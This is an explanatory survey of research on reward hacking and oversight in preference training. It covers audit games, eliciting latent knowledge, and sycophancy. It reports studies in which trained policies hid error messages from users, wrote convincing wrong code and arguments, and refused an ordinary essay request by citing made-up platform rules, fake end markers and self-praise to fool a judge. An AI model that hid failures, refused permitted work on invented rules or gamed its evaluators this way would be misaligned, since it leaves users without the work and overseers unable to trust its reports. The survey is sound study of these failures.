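Wang and colleagues ran a version of this. During training, each answer had some chance of an audit, in which the larger reward models' score replaced the small model's. Auditing 5% of answers raised the policy's win rate against the starting model from 66.6% to 68.0%. The game also predicts a modest gain at that rate, about a tenth of the excess error. When they added a penalty for scores that the larger models didn't support, the win rate was about 71% at the same audit rate.

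The researchers also varied the fine while holding its expected size fixed. Auditing 2% of answers with a heavy fine gave 67.2%, barely better than no audits, while auditing 20% with a fine a tenth as large gave 71.4%. They attributed part of the difference to noise, because under rare heavy fines a few punished answers dominate each update to the policy. In the simple game with no fines, only the share checked matters. All the models trained in this experiment were small, and the "truth" was determined by two reward models.

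Wang and colleagues also audited any answer that looked suspicious because one small reward model scored it much higher than another did. This gave the highest win rate of any partial audit, 73.1%, but the gain per audit was about the same as with random checks, and the share of answers audited rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit. The evidence for this clustering is weak because the difference from random audits was within the margin of error, but one would expect it from a policy that can learn the threshold, which random checks don't have.

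Things change if the checker is itself a model that training rewards. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a solver that gains something from a persuasive wrong answer and an auditor that chooses when to check. Honesty pays the solver when

chance of an audit × cost of being caught > gain from the wrong answer.

If the gain is 1 and the penalty for being caught is 5, the auditor has to check more than 20% of answers to deter dishonest ones. But each audit has a cost and earns the auditor a reward only when there is an error to catch, so auditing stops being worthwhile once most answers are honest.

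In equilibrium, the auditor checks just often enough to leave the solver indifferent between honesty and dishonesty, and the solver is honest just often enough to leave the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking. If the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 1 per audit and loses 2 more for a false alarm, Agarwal and colleagues' formula gives 75% honest answers. Doubling the solver's penalty from 5 to 10 halves the audit rate from 20% to 10% but leaves honesty at 75%, because the honest share depends only on the auditor's rewards. A developer who fixes the audit rate q in advance avoids this, but must run many checks that find nothing. Agarwal and colleagues instead kept adjusting both models' rewards during training, partly because the equilibrium is generally unstable. This reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by as much as 52%.

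### Independent information for the judge

Giving the judge more independent information raises γ, which in the table makes the answers nearly accurate even when r = 1. Accuracy depends on how much of the judge's opinion the policy can predict, which is different from how good the opinion is.

Suppose a judge ignores the shared report and relies only on a poor independent signal with γ = 0.25, which is typically off by $2. The policy can't predict those errors, so its best forecast of the verdict is its best estimate of the truth, and it answers accurately, with a squared error of 0.20. If the judge also reads the report, the verdict's squared error falls from 4 to 0.8, but the policy's rises from 0.20 to 0.71, because the policy has read the report too and can use it to predict the verdict. However, verdicts based only on the poor signal are very noisy, so training would need many more of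 them.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* says that, in general, maximizing the judge's score is the same as maximizing quality only if the score is an efficient estimate relative to what the policy knows. In this game, that means the policy can't predict the judge's errors. A judge who is smarter than the policy may still not meet this condition. In one of Arbital's examples, a policy solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and submits part of its answer. The judge can solve the puzzle too, but most of the judge's solutions don't match the submitted part, so the judge can't tell whether that part belongs to a full solution.

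Arbital considers letting the judge see the policy's thought processes, which in the game would mean giving the judge x. The judge's estimate then uses everything the policy knows, so the expected verdict equals E[θ] and the accurate answer is again the best one for any r. This works only if the judge gets x itself, because training would shape the policy's own account of x to please the judge, as it does the policy's other outputs.

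### Publishing the scoring guide

A scoring guide can contain information about the subject or information about the judge, and the two have different effects.

If the guide contains facts about the subject that both parties read, it raises α. As in Morris and Shin's game, that can make the answers better or worse. Take r = 1, β = 4 and γ = 1. With no shared signal, the policy's squared error is 0.25. With a shared signal of precision 1 it is 0.40, at precision 3 it is back to 0.25, and at precision 4 it is 0.21. In general, a shared signal makes the answers worse than having none if

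α + γ < rβ.

When r = 1, the signal does harm if the judge, even after reading it, has less information than the policy has privately. The policy then gives up its better information to match the judge's less informed opinion.

If the guide discloses the judge's own evidence, z, the policy can work out the verdict exactly. With r = 1 and α = γ = 1, the policy answers v, and its squared error rises from 0.40 to 0.50, even though the added information about the subject lowers the best error it could achieve from 0.20 to 0.17. In this example, publishing the guide improves the answers only when r is below a half, so developers would have to check more than half of the answers against the truth.

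A perfect rubric would cause no trouble, because the verdict would match the truth. *Demand characteristics: a threat model for reward seeking* points out that the two diverge when a rubric rewards a proxy, such as sounding confident.

Developers could keep the test secret instead. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies this for public leaderboards, where an evaluator judges a company that trains models. They prove that if the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters, no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee that the company trains for every task that matters. If the evaluator draws a task at random and keeps the pool private, the company does best by training for every task it thinks might come up.

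Keeping the tasks secret helps less over time, because each round shows the company some of them. In one version of the model, Truong and colleagues show that the harm is at most m/(m + N) of its maximum, where N is the number of possible tasks and m is the number the company has seen. With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 drawn per round, the bound is 9% of the maximum after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. Drawing fewer tasks reveals them more slowly but makes the scores noisier. A policy in training receives far more verdicts than a company gets from a leaderboard, so hiding a judge's leanings probably delays exploitation only briefly. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot hand learned to exploit a weakness in its raters' depth perception without being given any description of it.

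### Where a policy differs from a trader

A trader in these models is too small to move the price, but a policy writes what the judge reads, so it can change the verdict as well as predict it.

Letting the answer influence the judge can be useful. If the judge reads the answer and moves halfway towards it, the gap between answer and verdict halves, and the squared penalty for disagreeing falls to a quarter of its size. If developers also check some answers, the policy then has a weaker incentive to withhold information. With r = 0.75, it behaves as though r were 0.43.

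The trouble comes from whatever persuades regardless of the truth. Let the policy add an amount s of some persuasive feature, such as a confident tone or an impressive-looking citation. Each unit raises the judge's score by k, and the feature has a cost of cs²/2, perhaps because the starting model rarely writes that way. The payoff gains the terms

rks − cs²/2,

which are largest at s = rk/c. Neither θ, x nor a appears in that expression. The policy uses exactly as much persuasion for a false answer as for a true one, and the judge learns nothing from its presence. Random checks help here as well, since they lower r, but checking half the answers only halves the persuasion.

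Wang and colleagues found that a policy's behavior depends heavily on which feature its judge rewards. They asked policies about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, and also asked ordinary factual questions. A reward model built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, gave higher scores to confident details. Policies trained under it invented details about the nonexistent things 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% and 95% before this training. A reward model built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as an explanation of how to look something up. Policies trained under that one invented details only 17% and 30% of the time, but they had learned to deflect questions, including many that the starting models could answer. They left 67% and 98% of the ordinary questions unanswered, and their correct answers fell from 41% to 21% in one case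 and from 35% to 2% in the other.

An algorithm can also persuade through the answer itself. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) considers an algorithm that advises a loan manager who discounts high probabilities. When the algorithm reports an 80% chance of repayment, the manager acts as though it were 67%. An algorithm that has learned this can report 94%, and the manager then acts on 80%. This algorithm exaggerates to bring about the right decision, but one that gained from every approval could use the same knowledge. If the manager realizes that the algorithm is exaggerating and responds strategically, then in equilibrium the algorithm can convey only a range that contains the ideal decision, which is less information than an honest adviser could have given.

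### Reward models and raters paid to agree

Most policies train against a reward model, which predicts the raters' verdict v. A reward model that copies the raters exactly adds no further layer of belief, because its score is v, and the policy's forecast and best answer stay the same. The reward model also isn't trained to match anyone's opinion of its own scores. An imperfect copy adds errors, and the errors that the policy can learn to predict act like the bias b.

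Suppose a labelling company makes a share t of its raters' pay depend on matching the other raters, and the rest on being right. The raters are then playing Morris and Shin's game among themselves, and they treat their independent information as though its precision were γ(1 − t), which replaces γ in the policy's formula. With α = 1, β = 4, γ = 9 and r = 1, the policy gives its private knowledge a weight of 0.72 and has a squared error of 0.21 when raters are paid only for being right. If 90% of their pay depends on agreement, the weight falls to 0.38 and the error doubles to 0.42. The raters know as much as before, but their verdicts are now partly forecasts of other raters' verdicts. Higher-order beliefs therefore matter again, and an exact reward model passes their effects on to the policy.

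*Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* (Golub and Morris, 2020) analyzes what happens when people care almost entirely about agreeing with one another. If Ann mainly wants to match Bob, and Bob mainly wants to match Charlie, then Ann's choice depends on what she expects Bob to expect of Charlie. When people start with the same beliefs and receive different private information, they all choose close to what they believed at the outset, however good the information is. When they start with different beliefs but agree on how to interpret evidence, they can settle near the initial belief of whoever has the least precise information. Golub and Morris call this the tyranny of the least-informed. It can happen even when everyone's evidence is very good, as long as one person's is sufficiently worse than the rest. A panel of specialists and one novice, paid almost entirely for agreeing, could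 thus converge on what the novice thought before reading the answer. Averaging their verdicts wouldn't help, because the verdicts would already be nearly the same.

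## Human raters who see only part of the work

Raters often misjudge an answer because they can't see what it depends on or don't have time to check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, designed a thought experiment about this problem.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors, locks and traps too complicated for people to operate. The system's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions that lead to videos they would rate highly. Some of those actions stop a thief, but others lose the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. The blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022)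 gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. Raters see a diamond either way, so they give both outcomes the same rating.

To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to account for the photograph, because the video no longer depends on where the diamond is. The network therefore contains the fact that would change the raters' verdict. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means training a model to report such facts. The obvious method is to attach a second output to the predictor, called the *reporter*, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People supply answers for simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that the reporter will also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

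Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and answers with that. In simple cases people conclude the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and training can't separate them. If the diamond is gone but a photograph covers the lens so that no person could tell, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

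A single wrong label favours the human simulator, just as the judge's errors favoured the policy that repeated them in the 100-question test. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* considers the case where such errors are common and regular. It is a dialogue about the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the best prediction of people's ratings includes their systematic errors. One participant objects that training rewards real quality as well as apparent quality, so a system should learn some concern for real quality. The other replies that ratings slightly off everywhere do little harm, and that the danger lies in situations where ratings are wildly wrong.

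More labels of the same kind don't help, since each one records a person's judgment of a video, which is what the human simulator computes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore consider better labels. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the result. If the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, an observer might check for three and miss the one she used. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets some answers wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks for all 100, gets them right but still misses a trick that relies on physics nobody knows. Developers could use AI assistants to teach the labellers more physics. But the reporter could then imitate the best-informed person the assistants can produce, and the predictor may have learned things that the assistants can't practically explain.

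Other proposals are meant to favour the direct translator where labels can't. A penalty on complexity might do this, because the predictor has already located the diamond, whereas the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. But if the predictor represents the world atom by atom, translating may take more work than imitating a person, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator. Developers could also replace the predictor with one that works differently and see whether the reporter still answers fluently. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares this to testing a suspect translator of Chinese with a recording in Japanese.

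None of the dozen or so proposals was entirely satisfactory, and ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to send in more, called the problem unsolved in the worst case. By this worst-case standard, Christiano, Cotra and Xu reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it produces plainly wrong answers, so their argument doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

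### A hidden error message

The same problem can arise with a policy that is no cleverer than its rater. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. Let G be the true value of what happened and G_obs the value the rater expects after seeing the observation. Ordinary RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so in effect it trains the policy to maximize G_obs. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true value:

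E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G).

The *underestimation error*, E⁻, is the same thing in the other direction.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with a reference policy, if its average overestimation error is higher (raters overrate it more) and its average G_obs is higher (it looks better to them). The definition doesn't require the policy to intend anything or have beliefs about the rater.

In Lang and colleagues' example, an assistant installs a graphics driver, which always works and earns 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, a package of Nvidia software that requires the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The user dislikes this, so hiding a failure subtracts another point. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user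 thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or stopped after installing the driver.

| What happened | True value | What the log shows about CUDA | Value the user expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | success | 11 |
| Installation failed, error logged | −4 | error | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −5 | nothing | −2 |
| Assistant stopped after the driver | 1 | nothing | −2 |

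The −2 is the average of −5 and 1. An assistant that logs its errors averages 3.5 points, and the user estimates 3.5. One that hides them averages 3 points, but the user estimates 4.5, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. This meets both conditions for deceptive inflation, since the overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5 and the user's estimate rises from 3.5 to 4.5.

Hiding errors improves the system's rating unless the user is very suspicious. Until the user puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six, they rate an empty log higher than an admitted failure. When Lang and colleagues trained policies in a simulation of this example, the policies' behaviour switched at the threshold the formula predicted.

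Suspicion can also do damage. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so that the assistant should stop after the driver, and the user is 90% sure that an empty log conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1 point, but the user estimates its value at −4.4. Openly trying to install CUDA is worth −2.5, which the user estimates correctly. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that a policy reduces the average underestimation error but also reduces true value. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

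They also prove that if each state of the world always produces the same observation, and the policy that looks best differs from the one that is best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The two policies no longer differ if the user knows exactly which policy the assistant follows and reasons perfectly about it. A user who knew that the assistant always hid its failures would read an empty log as a failure. The weight formula in the finance model treats the judge's evidence as fixed, whereas this assistant gains by choosing what evidence the user gets.

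### Crediting feedback to what the rater believed

If developers know what a rater believed, they may be able to interpret the feedback correctly even when the belief was false. Lang and colleagues tried this by giving the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF had failed. The algorithm found the best policy in three of them.

It failed on the example in the table. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the user's feedback reveals only an average value for the two cases. If the user thinks the cases equally likely, the true values of 11 and 11 produce the same feedback as values of 1 with errors logged and 21 with errors suppressed. An algorithm that settles on the second pair will teach the assistant to suppress errors, and more feedback of this kind cannot correct it. One of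 the three successful settings had a similar ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop the idea into a general proposal. They start from the simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between an object and the camera, which made the rater believe it was grasping the object. Ordinary training treats the rater's approval as feedback on what the hand did. Lang and Forré propose treating it as feedback on what the rater believed the hand did, so that training reinforces grasping.

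People are unlikely to have a probability in mind for every sequence of events a system might have gone through. Lang and Forré therefore describe a belief by the strength of certain *features*, such as whether the hand grasped the object. The two sums are

true value = sum of (real strength of each feature × its worth to the rater)

rater's score = sum of (strength the rater believes in × its worth to the rater).

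Suppose a rater gives 8 points to a clip in which the hand only appears to grasp the object, and −2 to an otherwise identical clip in which the hand plainly misses. A developer who knows what the rater believed can work out that the rater values grasping at 10 points, even though neither clip contains a real grasp.

This requires developers to know which features the rater cares about, which ones the rater believes are present after each observation, and which ones really are present. They then have to infer only the worth of each feature. The rater's beliefs must also vary enough to separate the features. If raters always believe that grasping and lifting happen together, developers can't tell from their scores how much each is worth, which matters if the robot can do one without the other. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when no such ambiguity remains.

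Nobody can write down an exact model of a rater's beliefs, so one theoretical paper relaxes that requirement. A substitute model is good enough if it is complete and *covers* the true one. Covering roughly means that there is a linear translation from the substitute's features to the rater's features that agrees with the rater's beliefs about each observation. The paper suggests building a substitute from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but this proposal is preliminary.

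The proposal seems to run into the diamond problem again. Knowing that raters value real understanding helps only if something in the training process can recognize it when the raters can't. A network that can do this has to put what the system knows into the rater's terms, as the direct translator does.

### Raters with three or ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training makes models harder for real people to judge. Their raters had access to what they needed but too little time to check it all.

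In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers hired 35 raters through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the policy wrote a Python program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The researchers checked decisions about the questions against the verdicts of people who had no time limit, and decisions about the programs against an average of 34 tests per problem.

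They trained the question-answering policy in two ways, each with a different reward model. One model imitated earlier human verdicts on arguments of the same kind. The other learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had relied on about two simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

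Correctness barely improved in any of the three versions, but approval rose in all of them.

| Training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

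The last column is the false-positive rate. It covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong outputs with wrong outputs.

The other two columns show roughly where the extra approval went, because approving one more wrong output raises the error rate, while approving one more right output lowers it. If correctness stayed constant, practically all of the extra approval in programming went to wrong programs, and about 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points under the general reward model went to wrong answers. Under the task-specific reward model, approval of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approval of right answers fell by about 5, so those raters became worse at telling right from wrong, not just more trusting.

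Lower effort doesn't explain the raters' errors. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the policy was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy. A control experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. When the researchers rewarded policies for being correct, correctness rose and the false-positive rate increased much less.

The trained policies' wrong outputs had fewer obvious flaws. Before training, an argument might defend one answer and end up supporting the other. After training, arguments were more consistent, and invented evidence was more convincing. Programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that raters looked for first. In one case, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained policy's program. Yet the trained policy's program passed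 every test its rater wrote, while the untrained policy's program failed its rater's first test.

The policies could learn all of this without any belief about the raters, because the programming task rewarded them for passing simple tests and the raters' own tests were also simple. The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. Probes of this kind can identify faulty programs almost perfectly when the programs come from a model deliberately trained to sabotage its code, but the probe did little better than chance on these policies.

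It is less clear how far the result generalizes. The policies had only about 7 billion parameters, and the raters were of similar ability within each task and gave only a verdict of right or wrong. The programming result rests on ten raters, with a p-value of 0.049, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The question-answering result has a different weakness, which the programming task doesn't share. Wen and colleagues' list of training inputs for the policy and the task-specific reward model includes the question and answer options but not the passage. They also describe arguments that quote the passage, so the list may be incomplete. But if the passage was missing, the reward model couldn't have checked any argument against the text, and the policy had little to improve except how convincing it sounded.

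Lang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for behaviour like deceptive inflation, and Lang and Forré cite it as a case where false beliefs about what a model had done led to bad feedback. Both groups add an interpretation, but neither repeats the experiment.

### Agreeing with the user

When a user states an opinion in the prompt, the verdict becomes easier to predict, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes the best-known evidence that preference training encourages sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that raters in one of Anthropic's preference datasets were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training against reward models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model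 so flattering that it was unreliable.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* points out that most such evidence is observational. A model may become more sycophantic after RLHF without anyone knowing whether the cause is the reward model, the training algorithm or the two together. The paper separates them by asking what the algorithm does to a fixed reward. In the ideal case, RLHF changes the probability of each answer according to

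new probability ∝ old probability × e^(pressure × reward),

where the pressure is higher when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is lower.

Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, that agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user, and that the pressure is 1. Training raises agreement to 54%. If the model had started at 1%, agreement would rise to only 2.7%. A model that already answers confidently from its own knowledge therefore changes little under the same biased reward.

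Average scores can be misleading when the pressure is high. Suppose that every correction scores 1 point, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 4. Corrections score higher on average, 1 against 0.4. Agreement falls from 30% to 28% with a pressure of 0.25, but rises to 50% with a pressure of 1, because the higher pressure strongly favors the few agreeing answers that score 4. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only the early stages of training, would expect sycophancy to decline.

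The paper also measured how much reward models favoured agreement across a range of models and datasets, in some cases after deliberately adding bias. A preference for agreement was common and predicted which way behaviour would drift. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of models before and after training, because it connects the change in behaviour to a measured property of the reward. It also fits the small changes that Wang and colleagues saw under reward models that neither favoured nor penalised agreement. Preference training evidently increases sycophancy when the reward favours it, which happens often but not always.

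### When honesty pays but sycophancy persists

The system modelled in *Epistemic Traps* wrongly assumes that honesty and agreement are opposites, so that if agreeing wins approval 60% of the time, honesty must win it 40% of the time. It estimates how often agreement wins approval from the feedback on its own answers:

estimate = share of agreeing answers × their approval rate + share of honest answers × (1 − their approval rate).

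If the estimate is above a half, the system agrees with the user. Otherwise it answers honestly.

Suppose users actually approve of 80% of honest answers and 60% of sycophantic ones. A system that always agrees gets 60% approval, estimates that honesty would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. If it is always honest instead, it gets 80% approval and stays honest. The outcome depends on how often the system agrees at the start, and above 75% it will settle on sycophancy.

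A system with a correct model would choose honesty whenever honesty earned more approval than sycophancy. With the mistaken model, honesty is the only stable outcome if users approve of more than half of honest answers and fewer than half of sycophantic ones. Cutting approval of sycophancy from 60% to 40% would therefore make a system that always agrees switch to honesty, because it would infer that honesty gets 60%. Raising approval of honesty from 80% to 90% would not change that system, because it never gives the honest answers that would earn the approval. If both approval rates are below half, the system keeps switching, because whichever kind of answer it gives earns less than 50% approval and it infers that the other kind would earn more.

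The paper tested these predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered users who had made factual errors. They then received simulated approval or disapproval, and could see the last ten results in their prompt. Over 50 rounds, they rarely chose sycophancy when honesty usually won approval and sycophancy usually didn't. When both usually won approval, the results varied widely, and models often got stuck in sycophancy. When neither usually won approval, the models switched between honesty and sycophancy more often.

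These tests never changed the models' weights, so they show how models respond to feedback within a prompt and don't directly test RLHF. A training algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt can work without the assumption that honesty and agreement are opposites. If honest answers win approval 80% of the time and sycophantic ones 60%, it will favour honesty on average, as long as the samples include both. A model seems more likely to be misled by that assumption in a long conversation where it has agreed from the start, because it sees only how the user reacts to agreement.

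## AI judges trained to imitate a stronger judge

An AI judge can read a long passage in seconds, so it doesn't run out of time as a human rater does. But a large model is expensive to run on every answer in training, and one way to save money is to train a small model to reproduce the large model's verdicts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a judge works better if it reasons in writing before it gives a score.

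The *reference judge* was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights and readable reasoning. It produced the verdicts used to train the small judges, and later scored the policies trained with those judges. The tasks were everyday requests, such as for essays or advice, which have no answer key.

### Two kinds of small judge

The reference judge scored answers from many different models on a scale from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 examples. The small judges were Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. A non-reasoning judge learned to output the score and nothing else. A reasoning judge learned to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its score, and then practised with reinforcement learning. The reward for each practice verdict was

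1 − (its score − reference score)² / 81,

so a verdict three points off earned 0.89. An unusable reply earned −1. The practice mainly cured badly formatted replies, which fell from 5–10% of the total to less than 1%.

The researchers then stopped training the judges and used them to train three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps on requests that the judges had not seen.

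### Two sets of scores

Most policies ended up with nearly the maximum score from the judge that trained them, whether or not that judge used reasoning. But for policies trained under non-reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose for a while and then fell steeply. A larger training judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. Similarly, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that larger judges of mathematics answers were fooled less deeply than smaller ones from the same family. But even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

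*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had measured this rise and fall in detail, using a large reward model in place of people and training smaller ones on its choices. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's. In *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one the small reward model scores highest, the large model's score follows d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Under reinforcement learning it follows d(α − β log d), which also rises and falls. Here α measures the early gain and β the damage from over-optimisation, and β shrank as the small reward model grew. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) worked out that the peak grows only with the square root of the logarithm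 of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of their law, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raise the peak by about 40%. The KL divergence that developers can safely allow grows with the logarithm itself. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might stop holding once policies could actively manipulate the reward model, and the reasoning judges produced a case of this.

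With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Anyone who treated the reference judge as ground truth would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

### An essay that broke an invented rule

Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring outputs and found that the policies had learned to refuse. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to become successful. The trained Llama policy replied that the platform's rules didn't allow it to write text, and offered help with other topics. It then printed a line marking the end of the response, followed by a comment that the response had correctly refused the task. Next, it made up rules banning essays, personal development plans and texts of any set word count, and stated several more times that the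 request broke the rules. The policy used this strategy consistently in more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected.

The reference judge gave the refusal a 9. Its written reasoning treated the invented policy as real and noted no adversarial content, despite instructions to treat everything between two markers as the answer under review and to give a very poor rating to any answer crafted to win a high score. The trick still worked after the researchers added rules against it. Refusing is the right answer to a forbidden request, so the trained model could score well by making the request look forbidden. Like the assistant that hid its error messages, it gained by misleading the judge about the situation.

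The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a judge, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. A score of 50% means the judge rates the two models equally overall. The table gives scores after the benchmark's correction for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
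| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by a judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by a judge that scores single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

The policy in the second row came from a further experiment, in which the reasoning judge picked the better of two answers. Its outputs contained fake end-of-file markers, self-praise, and requirements that the user had never set but the output met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and mark the rival answer down for missing them. Without the style correction, this policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, well ahead of o3. The two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

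### What the small judges copied

In Liu and colleagues' tests, as in Plesner and colleagues', the judges that agreed more with the stronger model didn't always train the policies that model scored higher. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Small judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
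| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | rose, then fell steeply |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | similar fall |
| Reasoning, 8B, never shown the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | similar fall |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained on medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | mixed, lower on average than with long reasoning |
| Reasoning, 4B, trained on long reasoning | 85.9 | rose to a very high level |
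| Reasoning, 8B, trained on long reasoning | 89.3 | rose to a very high level |

Three of these judges have an agreement of about 86 but trained very different policies. The 4B judge has the lowest agreement in the table, yet the reference judge scored its policies far higher than those of the 14B judge with rubrics. Agreement on a fixed set of ordinary answers is evidently a poor predictor of how a judge will score the strange answers a policy finds after a thousand steps.

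Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential, and that detailed supervision of the reasoning process may matter more than supervision of the verdict. But a judge that learned this reasoning as well as the scores probably also picked up the reference judge's weaknesses, so whatever fooled it also fooled the reference judge. A judge that learned only the scores made mistakes of its own, which the policy exploited but the reference judge could detect. Another possible explanation is that any reasoning judge resists simple tricks and forces the policy to find better ones. However, the judges that learned to reason without seeing the reference judge's reasoning trained policies that fooled only their own judge, which counts against this explanation.

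Like Wen and colleagues' policies, these policies could have learned their trick without any beliefs about the judge. One would expect the long, slow start and sudden rise if they had found a high-scoring refusal by chance.

### Asking another judge

Whether it helps to have a different judge check the finished policy depends on how many errors the two judges share. Suppose Judge A and Judge B grade the same 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and each judge is wrong on 10. As in the earlier 100-question test, a policy trained by Judge A repeats Judge A's 10 errors. Judge B then grades this policy and a truthful one.

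| Errors that A and B share | B's score for the truthful policy | B's score for the policy that copies A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (typical if errors are independent) | 90 | 82 |
| 5 | 90 | 90 |
| 8 | 90 | 96 |

When the two judges' errors are independent, Judge B's scores reveal the copying policy. Once the judges share more than half their errors, Judge B scores the copying policy above the truthful one, and adding a second judge makes the evaluation worse. This happens because Judge B accepts false answers that match its own errors.

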